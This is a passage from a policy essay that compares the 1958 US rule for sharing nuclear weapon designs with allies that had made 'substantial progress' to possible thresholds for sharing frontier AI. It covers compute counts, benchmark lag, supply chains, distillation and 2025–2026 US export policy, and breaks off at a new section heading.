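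Canada did not try to qualify, although it had been a partner in the wartime project, had plenty of uranium and could expect a friendlier hearing in Washington than France. Its government must have valued having its own bomb so little that the prospect of American designs made no difference. Meeting the committee's standard would have cost far more than a first bomb, so the estimate makes Canada look closer to the threshold than it was.

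Sweden seemed much closer to building nuclear weapons. The historian Thomas Jonter studied the archives of the Swedish defense research institute, FOA, for the country's nuclear regulator. His *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) shows that FOA began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. By 1955, two years earlier than other scholars had thought, Sweden had what Jonter calls latent capacity, meaning that it could have begun concrete preparations to make them. The State Department's analysts expected Sweden to decide within a decade to build the bomb, and to pay for it by cutting its conventional forces.

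In July 1958, the month the American amendment became law, the Swedish parliament put off the decision on making nuclear weapons and allowed only research on protection against them. Jonter attributes the compromise to divisions in Sweden, above all within the governing Social Democratic movement. A neutral country could not meet the American law's alliance test even if it built bombs, so the law offered Sweden nothing and p was zero.

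When Swedish officials realized in the mid-1950s that building a bomb would cost much more than they had thought, they explored buying weapons from the United States instead, according to *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin*, a study from the Swedish radiation safety authority. The Americans refused, saying their law allowed such help only to countries with a mutual defense agreement.

Sweden gave up its plans when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) lists rising public opposition, conflict with the civilian nuclear program, American discouragement and stronger international norms among the reasons. Cole's *Atomic Bombast* puts more weight on politics, arguing that Swedish leaders feared the political consequences and found the bomb incompatible with Sweden's peaceful self-image. Either way, the benefits of a bomb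 shrank and the drawbacks grew until building one made no sense, and American sharing policy toward allies had little to do with it.

West Germany and Italy were much further from the threshold. West Germany had promised by treaty not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. The State Department's analysts added that it had no assured supply of uranium and nowhere to test a weapon. They did not expect Italy to make weapons within ten years, because its government could hardly justify the effort even for simple fission bombs.

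Both countries were interested in sharing the cost, and in 1957 they joined France in a project to research and develop nuclear weapons. De Gaulle canceled it after he returned to power in 1958 because he did not want to arm West Germany. If three allies split a cost of 80 evenly and each valued a joint weapon as highly as its own, each would pay about 27 for something worth 60, and all three would take part. A leader with a threshold rule therefore has to decide whether a joint program counts. The committee had at least partly settled this with the words "on its own."

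*Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a 1963 American intelligence estimate, judged that a minimal weapons capability was increasingly within reach of countries without one. It counted eight countries besides France that could afford an operational nuclear force within ten years, and judged that probably only China had started on one. It was wrong about Israel, which France was helping, but Israel had no defense treaty with the United States and could not have qualified. If the 1958 rule had set off a race among the allies, some sign of it should have appeared within five years.

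Lanoszka argues instead that allies turn to nuclear weapons when they lose confidence in American protection, especially when they expect the United States to withdraw troops. Australia tried to get tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963. When that failed, at a time when it doubted both British and American commitments in Asia, it began work on its own capability. Norway, which had difficult terrain and the American deterrent to protect it, barely considered a bomb. On this account, B varies greatly between allies and over time, and pV adds little to it.

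### Rewarding those who build over those who abstain

Under the threshold rule, an ally that builds may get American designs, and an ally that abstains gets none. The leader can offer an ally something for abstaining, such as protection, training or a role in the alliance's plans. In the example, the ally gains 10 by building when p is 0.6, so an offer worth more than 10 would stop it. If building cost it 50 instead of 80, it would gain 40, and the offer would have to be worth more than 40. Without the threshold rule, an offer worth more than 10 would be enough to stop this second ally. The rule raises the required offer by 30, the value of the ally's chance of getting the designs.

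The United States made offers of this kind when it provided warheads and training to NATO allies. In May 1957, before the warhead offer or the amendment, State Department analysts tried to predict how each country would react. They thought West Germany would probably accept weapons for its forces without the warheads, and would care most about being treated equally with other NATO members. They expected France to want weapons under its own control, and not to accept American nuclear forces stationed in France as a substitute for a French bomb. They expected Sweden to refuse any gift of weapons, since accepting would compromise its neutrality.

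The predictions held for both West Germany and France. But that does not show that the threshold rule made abstaining from nuclear weapons less attractive, because the analysts did not mention weapon designs as a reward and the two countries differed in many other ways.

The rule may also have raised the value of a bomb to allies (B), which the model treats as fixed. After July 1958, an ally needed a bomb to have equal standing with Britain. That September de Gaulle wrote to Eisenhower asking for a share, with the Americans and the British, in directing Western strategy. The museum describes him as frustrated by France's exclusion from the Anglo-American partnership. Suppose the rule raises the value of a bomb from 60 to 85 because having one now puts a country in the top rank. The ally in the example would then build even if it were sure the Americans would never share anything. This effect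 is hard to measure, and de Gaulle wanted equality with Britain long before Congress changed the law. But any rule that sorts allies into two classes risks having this effect.

The committee's demand for a whole weapons industry also encouraged larger programs, since an ally content with a few simple bombs for prestige had to expand to get the designs. A leading country that dislikes other countries' arsenals would not want to encourage this, although a lower threshold would have been worse in another way, because more countries could have reached it.

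### Exaggerating and hiding

Each increase of 0.1 in p is worth 5 to the ally in the example, so the ally would give up as much as 5 to make its program look more advanced if doing so raised p by 0.1.

There is little evidence that any ally exaggerated its progress to meet the threshold. British ministers' false claims about the 1957 yields did not fool the American observers, and France offered to open its program to an American mission. Weapon designers are harder to fool than legislators or newspapers, and since the recipient wants a long exchange with them, they would probably detect a bluff at the first technical meeting.

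Countries had a stronger reason to hide their programs. Jonter found that FOA, Sweden's defense research institute, went beyond protection research at least a couple of times, and he concludes that the government had adopted the term partly to escape criticism while the institute worked out what it would take to make a bomb. Israel kept its program quiet enough that Washington had few ways left to stop it by the time American intelligence agencies understood how far it had gone.

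The United States opposed most unfinished programs and rewarded only a finished one. An ally facing both policies does best to keep quiet about its program while it is vulnerable to pressure and disclose everything once it is near the threshold. This is the worst pattern for the leader, which learns about the program too late to offer anything in exchange for stopping.

### Why the leader moves the line

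Before an ally builds a bomb, a leader that wants fewer nuclear powers would like the ally to expect no help. Once the ally has built one, its money is spent, and the leader can reconsider whether sharing is worthwhile. If the leader refuses, an ally that spent 80 in the hope of help has a bomb worth 60 and is 20 worse off than if it had never started. The leader can refuse without breaking a promise by saying that the standard is higher than the ally thought.

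An ally that expects this will lower its estimate of p, and in the example it stops building once p is 0.4 or less. So the vagueness of "substantial progress" probably helped limit the spread of weapons. McCone could turn the French down without naming a standard they could meet. A published standard of, say, ten tests and two factories would have been fairer, but it would also have let any government calculate what it had to spend to qualify, and p would have been close to 1.

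The threshold became a matter for bargaining. In the same conversation with McCone, Perrin, saying he spoke only for himself, suggested that American help with underground testing might let France join an agreement to stop tests much sooner. Goldschmidt pointed out that a test ban need not end the American military exchange with Britain, so it need not rule out one with France. McCone granted that this might turn out to be right. Kennedy was also promoting a test ban when he declared in 1963 that France had qualified.

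Moving the threshold also hurts the leading country. If allies believe that eligibility depends on the president's mood, the rule loses most of its value as a way to reward them, including any that have already built weapons and might accept limits in return for help. France got little help under the law after 1963 and accepted few limits.

### Help for countries far below the threshold

The best-known research on what happens when a nuclear power helps a country that has no bomb is by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. *Importing the Bomb* (2009) collects every case he could verify of what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance between 1945 and 2000. He counted help with designing or building weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Twelve countries received such help, and three of them, China, Israel and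 Pakistan, had acquired weapons by 2000. Six other countries acquired weapons without it.

Kroenig then estimated that the help raised a country's risk of acquiring weapons by more than 700 per cent, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and form of government. Among countries that already had a weapons program, the estimated increase was 338 per cent. When he matched each recipient with similar countries that had received nothing, to check that the recipients were not simply different from everyone else, the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200 per cent.

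The exact figures are not very reliable, because the statistical model rests on only nine acquisitions. Suppliers also chose whom to help, and the governments most determined to get a bomb probably asked hardest. Kroenig could match countries on income but not on determination. Still, his cases are consistent with help making a difference. Israel went from a small research reactor in 1958 to an assembled weapon by 1967, after France had built it a plutonium plant and provided a weapon design. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, got none, and still has no weapons.

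This supports one half of the 1958 bargain, the ban on giving designs and weapons material to countries that could not yet make their own weapons. It cannot show whether the promise of help after the threshold led any country to build weapons. To test that, a researcher would need to know what each government thought its chances were, and governments rarely wrote this down. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence in the research as a whole that the nuclear policies of nuclear powers affect the spread of weapons.

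The American condition also did not cover other kinds of help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even seemingly harmless civil assistance, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Taiwan received its first reactor from the United States in 1956 and began a weapons program in 1967. Fuhrmann's result may partly reflect governments asking for reactors because they wanted the option of a bomb. But if he is right even in part, a high threshold for sharing weapon designs does little good when the supplier is helping the same countries toward a bomb by other means.

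The Soviet Union did nearly the opposite with China. In October 1957 it agreed to help China develop nuclear weapons and to supply a sample bomb, although China had no bomb, enriched uranium or plutonium of its own. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviets sent key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig writes that Moscow acted partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted to strengthen its ally.

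The Soviets changed their minds as relations soured. In June 1959 they told China that they would not send the sample bomb, and in 1960 they withdrew their experts. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested its first weapon in October 1964. China had wanted a bomb before the Soviet help began, so it might well have built one without that help, but later.

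Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that a supplier's strategic position best explains whether it provides such help. The more powerful a country is compared with the recipient, the more it stands to lose if the recipient gets the bomb, and the less willing it is to help. A common enemy makes it more willing. In the Soviet case the two motives conflicted, and the common enemy mattered more for about two years, long enough for the Soviets to deliver equipment they could not get back.

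The substantial progress condition would have ruled out this help at any point. It would also have protected a supplier that later decided to stop sharing, since an ally with a weapons industry is much less affected when that happens. When American authorizations lapsed in the late 1960s, Britain carried on with what it had.

A supplier also loses control of what the recipient passes on. Between 1981 and 1986 China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, and Pakistan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States refused to share designs with France because it considered France insufficiently advanced. France was helping Israel at the time, and because it had received no American designs, no American restriction applied to what it shared. Britain had promised not to pass on what it learned. A 1958 agreement with France might have included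 a similar promise, though de Gaulle was unlikely to give it and Congress would not have agreed to share designs in return.

### A date in place of a threshold

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968, separates countries by date. Under Article IX a nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other country that joins promises not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help it do so.

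For a country that had not tested by then, p fell to zero and stayed there, however good its weapons became. The ally in the example again compares 60 with 80 and does not build. Nobody could rush to meet the date, because it had already passed when the treaty opened. A date two years in the future would have encouraged every government with a half-finished program to hurry, by giving it a deadline and a guaranteed reward for meeting it.

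The treaty's 1967 cutoff also limits the 1958 law. On its own, the law would still let an American president share designs with any ally that built up a large enough weapons industry. If West Germany had done so in 1980, its progress could have been as substantial as Britain's, but the United States had promised in the treaty not to help it. In practice, only the two allies that tested before 1967 can ever qualify under the 1958 condition.

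A fixed date cannot lower the value of a bomb to a country that feels threatened. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing in 2006. These countries found building a bomb worthwhile without a promise of American designs. The date also did not stop suppliers from rewarding a country that had crossed the line late. In 2008 the United States and other supplier countries agreed to allow civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and kept its weapons.

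For countries that joined, it is difficult to separate the effect of the date from that of the rest of the treaty. Australia signed, but Prime Minister John Gorton said the signature was not binding until ratification, and he kept open the option of building a bomb. Australia ratified in 1973 under a Labor government that did not want to pay for a bomb while planning universal health care and free university education. Lanoszka sees no sign that American pressure decided the matter. Signing had become easier for Australia because West Germany and Japan had signed. A country gives up less by forgoing nuclear weapons when its rivals and peers do too, and the United States could not bring that about through a rule about its own secrets.

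## What would count as substantial progress in AI

The Joint Committee could list what a nuclear power needed: laboratories, factories, a test site and people to run them. It could also expect nuclear tests to be hard to hide. A government writing a similar rule for AI would have less evidence to judge by, because a company can secretly train a frontier model in a data center. Four measures of progress are plausible: the computing power a developer has used, how far its models trail the best, how much of the supply chain its country owns, and whether the developer can test a powerful model and protect it from theft.

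### Computing power

Lawmakers have used the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach it in just under twelve days.

The developer's logs give the exact count, but most labs keep it secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a building holds, but that doesn't tell them what ran on those chips.

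On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He warned that regulators who relied on 10²⁶ alone would miss some capable models. Anthropic, he said, had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

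In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. A commenter pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even so, a developer can now get close to the frontier with less computing power than the usual line assumes.

A lower threshold suits a regulator, who wants to catch every dangerous model. A government deciding whom to trust with secrets worries instead about admitting the wrong developers, and a lower threshold would let in some that spent a lot on poor methods. Britain's second Grapple shot got its high yield from a large amount of expensive material, not from an advanced design. A rich applicant could similarly reach a high operation count by running a wasteful method for longer.

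What to count is also disputed. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which work should count if governments or companies limited the computing power used to improve AI. They expected companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, so they preferred to count too much rather than too little. Under a threshold rule, the applicant wants a high count, so a broad definition would make cheating easier.

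### Months behind the best model

Anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, so a developer's lag behind the leader is the easiest measure for outsiders to check.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each model, he counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither the model nor its score had changed. Under a rule requiring a lag of at most 90 days, Moonshot would have qualified in November and become ineligible at the start of December.

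The 1958 law required only that a country "has made" progress, so past progress was enough. That is a weaker test for AI, because a developer that was near the frontier in 2024 and then stopped would have little to offer two years later, whereas a bomb design from 1958 still works.

The size of the lag also depends on who measures it and what they test, so an official could find a figure to support either counting China as a near-peer or not. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It also reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on the same index, but an October item in its *Data Insights* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reported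 a performance gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models.

A fixed score would soon stop distinguishing anyone, though it would not lapse as Moonshot's ninety days did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about 5-fold a year two years later. So a threshold set at today's best score would lose most of its meaning in the first year.

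Those figures are for running a model. Training one costs far more, but an applicant may not have to. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A ministry with a few good computers could then reach last year's threshold by downloading an open model.

Another problem with a threshold in index points is that the index itself changes. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so no single set of tests can compare models over several years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter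 for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Applicants can choose favorable tests. When Moonshot announced the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A developer can also train its model on questions that resemble the test.

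The leader's position is uncertain too. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached Kimi's score with private models before any public model did, so Moonshot's true lag could have been longer than 93 days.

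Developers have begun to publish their own measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's figures and proposed that labs set common limits based on loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's figures and some objections. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare.

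### Owning the whole chain

The measure closest to the committee's 1958 definition would be whether a country has its own chips, data centers, researchers and history of training runs. Much of this is visible from outside, since analysts can study satellite images of data centers and chip makers know what they have sold. These resources also change slowly, since a chip factory takes years to build.

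Taken literally, a test of ownership would exclude the United States. American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using Dutch machines, and pairs them with mostly Korean memory. China comes closer to owning every link in the supply chain. Huawei designs its own AI chips and runs data centers on them, though Epoch AI estimates that its center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The test could therefore rank China above every American ally.

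A softer version might require most of the chain, but a wealthy country can buy the visible parts. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) studied four projects that American companies announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In the Emirates, Microsoft runs the cloud and AI software in data centers owned by the local company G42. G42 is also paying for Stargate UAE, a planned campus where OpenAI and other American companies are expected to run the models. Chavez uses the term "hybrid sovereignty" for this arrangement, in which the host owns the buildings and American companies keep control of much of what happens inside them.

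The first phase of Stargate UAE was planned to have about 100,000 advanced chips, enough by the earlier arithmetic to perform 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. The Emirates could therefore pass a test of computing power even if no Emirati engineer knew how to design a frontier model. Owning chips and building models are separate activities even in the leading countries. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

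### Testing and protecting a model

A government could instead ask whether the applicant can find a powerful model's dangerous abilities before release and keep thieves from copying its weights. Inspectors could check some of this directly, for example by planting a hidden fault in a model to see whether the applicant's evaluators find it, or by hiring hackers to try to steal a dummy file. But an applicant could tighten security for the inspection and relax it afterward.

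Unlike the others, this measure does not change with prices or algorithms, though the tests would have to get harder as models and attackers improved. But it does not measure progress, since a country with no model of its own could pass and a leading developer could fail. It is closer to the security guarantees that the 1954 Act required from every ally. It is also circular, because an ally that has never held a frontier model can prove only that it has guarded something less valuable.

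METR's experience shows how hard it is to verify a developer's skill. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had a high level of access, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. Both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they had.

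An ally applying for American secrets would face the same difficulty, because the records that best prove a lab's skill are the ones its competitors most want to see. Britain risked little by describing its bomb designs at Albuquerque, but a French AI company would have more reason to worry that its methods would reach American competitors.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be a better model for inspection than a published benchmark, though so far it is one company's plan.

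### Copied abilities and downloaded models

All the score-based measures depend on the assumption that a developer's model reflects the developer's own work. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, breaks that assumption. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and saves the replies, including any reasoning shown. It then trains its own weaker model to reproduce those replies until that model can give similar answers to new questions.

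The copier needs only hosted access to the original model. If it collected 500,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), it would have a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at $10 per million. The copier still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, and the copy will usually be weaker than the original. But the copier skips much of the expensive work of finding out which methods produce good answers. Negative guidance offered the French a similar way to shorten their search for methods that worked.

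In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a set of small models made in this way. It had trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model, so each model combined the work of two companies.

A foreign developer can raise its model's score through distillation, which means training the model on the outputs of American products. Under a threshold rule, each American release can therefore help the developer look more advanced and eventually qualify for more American help. Countries had no comparable way to improve their nuclear test results.

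Open weights cause a related problem, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a model learned from the answers of another company's model unless its developer describes the training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

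Suppose Norvia, the imaginary ally from 1959, downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, trains it for a few weeks on Norvian documents and renames it. On benchmarks Norvia is now about three months behind the United States, but its engineers have learned only to adapt a frontier-class model, not to build one. The committee's words "on its own" would exclude Norvia, and an inspector who compared the two models' weights would probably notice the similarity. If Norvia instead distilled Kimi into a model of its own design, the inspector could not detect this by comparing weights.

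The best way to check progress is probably to examine how the developer did the work. A developer that trained its own model has intermediate versions of it, records of failed experiments, and staff who can explain their choices. Inspectors could also ask the developer to train a small model from scratch while they watch. These checks require the kind of visit that France offered in 1960 and McCone declined.

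### Who would qualify in late 2026

The table applies the measures to the countries most likely to matter. It leaves out operation counts, because few developers publish them.

| Country | Models | Supply chain | Defense treaty with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The frontier | Chip design and the largest data centers, but relies on Taiwan for most leading chips | Not applicable |
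| China | The best open-weight model, about three months behind | Its own chips, data centers and researchers, with much less computing power | No |
| France | Mistral, a domestic developer behind the leaders | Researchers and data centers, with imported AI chips | Yes, through NATO |
| Britain | Headquarters of Google DeepMind, which an American company owns | Researchers, with imported AI chips | Yes, through NATO |
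| South Korea | Domestic models behind the leaders | Much of the world's memory for AI chips | Yes |
| Japan | Domestic models behind the leaders | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Domestic models behind the leaders | Data centers with American chips, some under American operation | No |

If Washington defined substantial progress as being no more than six months behind the best public model, the Chinese developer Moonshot would qualify on Raschka's figures. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, also counts several organizations in both China and the United States near the frontier of AI capability. China would still fail the 1958 law's other main test because it has no alliance with the United States.

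France, Britain, South Korea and Japan would easily pass the alliance test, but they would probably all miss the six-month line. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists two from the French company Mistral, both in 2023, and none from Britain, South Korea or Japan. Every model it lists from February to August 2026 is Chinese. The timeline leaves out closed models, so it is weak evidence about any one country. The result is clearer with a ninety-day line, because on December 3 even Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the world, fell just outside it, and so did every allied open-weight model.

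The Gulf states would fail both tests, though they could do well on computing power if the planned campuses open on schedule.

Britain would have the strongest case if the rule were based on progress in testing AI models rather than building them. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models from leading American companies before their release. France, Japan and South Korea have set up similar bodies. Such an institute could make good use of an American model, but it does not run the kind of development program that the 1958 condition required.

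No country clearly passes both a progress test and an alliance test in AI. In 1958 Britain passed both, as a nuclear power and an ally, whereas the Soviet Union had made substantial progress but was an adversary. The closest AI developers outside the United States are Chinese, and a rule that closely copied the 1958 conditions would, for now, let the United States share with nobody.

### Governments held the bombs, companies hold the models

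In 1958 the American and British governments owned the weapons they discussed and controlled the laboratories that designed them. Companies own nearly all frontier models, so a government that wants to share one with an ally must persuade or compel the owner. The American government also has less control over what companies know. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they conclude that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers algorithms and not weights. If they are right, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than the methods for producing another model, although those methods are the closest counterpart to weapon designs.

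On the receiving side, it is unclear whose progress to count. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, and it still has its headquarters there. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the frontier models of 2025 but counts every frontier model since 2023 as American. A threshold rule based on ownership would give Britain no credit for work that its own residents did, while one based on location might let Britain qualify because of a company whose American parent could move the work elsewhere. A country could also pass or fail because someone sold a company, even if its scientists knew no more or less than before.

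The United States could apply the test to companies instead. Most of the near-peers would then be American competitors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the rule would mainly govern what they told each other. Foreign companies would still need their governments to meet the alliance test, because companies don't sign defense treaties. The French government could promise to protect American information, but Mistral would hold it, and Mistral's shareholders include Dutch and American companies.

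Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement, with input from both governments, to protect Microsoft's technology and follow American export law. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. According to Chavez, it appears to apply only to the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers. Britain's 1958 promise, by contrast, covered its whole weapons program, because the British government owned all of it.

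## How governments ration access to AI among allies in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the American government has tried several ways of deciding which countries may have American chips and models. Officials have considered whether a recipient would guard the technology, pay for it or help the United States compete with China, but none of their approaches has depended on how good a country's own AI is. The policy has also changed often. The Biden administration issued the most detailed scheme in its last days, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

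### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen favored partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, faced almost no restrictions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect BIS to refuse nearly everything. All other countries could buy chips up to a limit.

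BIS said that the favored governments had measures to stop chips from reaching adversaries, and economies in which companies would make good use of AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It did not choose them by alliance. The list included Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defense treaty with the United States, and left out nineteen NATO members, including Poland, Greece and Turkey.

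BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) limited each country in the large middle group to 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027. The White House equated 26.9 million units with about 1,700 advanced chips, so the limit came to roughly 50,000 chips. A government could raise its limit to as much as 100,000 chips by giving Washington formal assurances. Approved companies could each install up to about 320,000 chips in a single country by 2027 if they met detailed standards for guarding buildings, vetting staff and avoiding Chinese suppliers.

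According to Morrison Foerster, BIS set the company limits one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. This is nearly the reverse of the 1958 condition, under which Congress let an ally have weapon designs once it had built an arsenal. BIS let most countries have chips only if the chips would not let them train the most advanced models. The country limit was looser than it sounds, because 50,000 chips in one data center could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a month. BIS therefore also barred approved companies from training the strongest models outside the favored countries without permission.

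The control on weights covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer needed a license to send these weights anywhere in the world unless the recipient was headquartered in the favored group, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. Recipients headquartered in the group needed no license but had to store the weights in a secure facility. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, limit how fast data could leave any system with access to them, and have an outside assessor certify parts of its security every year.

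BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad in data centers full of American chips, and over altered versions of those weights. The United States had made a similar claim in the 1960s, when it said that Britain's enrichment project with West Germany and the Netherlands used American information.

A closed model was exempt from the control if it was no better than the models anyone could already download. BIS set the limit at the number of operations needed to train a model that matched the best open model on an average of widely used benchmarks. If that number was 3 × 10²⁶, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a license, even though the basic limit was 10²⁶. The limit would rise whenever somebody released a better open model.

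The exemption is close to Dulles's 1957 test, which depended on what the Soviets already knew. It also gave the publisher of the best open model some power over American export law. By late 2026 that publisher would have been China's Moonshot.

BIS let approved data center companies sell customers the use of a model over a network. It said it would restrict this only if it placed equal restrictions on data centers in the United States.

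On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage to relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

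### The exports program

Two months after dropping the diffusion rule, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI abroad as complete packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required companies to form groups, each led by an American company, and offer everything from chips to finished applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value was supposed to come from the United States, and Americans had to own at least 51 per cent of the company behind any closed model. Chinese companies could not take part.

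The groups that Commerce chooses may get help from American diplomats, faster review of export licenses and referrals for government financing, but Commerce guarantees none of these. It had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups under 19 lead companies and announced a second route for groups that form around a particular deal, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

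Commerce judges each package by whether it serves the American national interest, without a scoring formula. Applicants have a stronger case if their target country is choosing between American technology and that of a country such as China. A government with a Chinese offer is therefore worth more effort than an ally that would never accept one. IFP, a Washington think tank, made this argument openly, advising Commerce to spend its limited money on countries like Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia and to avoid subsidizing sales in the European Union, where American companies already do well.

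A country with money to invest can get more access to AI than the program's ordinary terms offer. The United Arab Emirates has no defense treaty with the United States, but the Emirati company G42 is paying for the Stargate UAE campus. American officials held a year of intensive talks with the Emirates on AI agreements before Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, and IFP doubts that they could do the same for dozens of countries at once.

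One clause gives some credit for a country's own ability. In exceptional cases Commerce may let a foreign company supply the models or most of the hardware as a "national champion", but only in a package for its home country. France, for example, could ask for a package that runs Mistral's models on American chips, while Ireland has no such developer to put forward. Commerce sets no level of skill that a champion must reach, but it must find that the company's participation helps the United States. The country gains a place for its own company's product but no access to American methods.

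### Eighteen days in June

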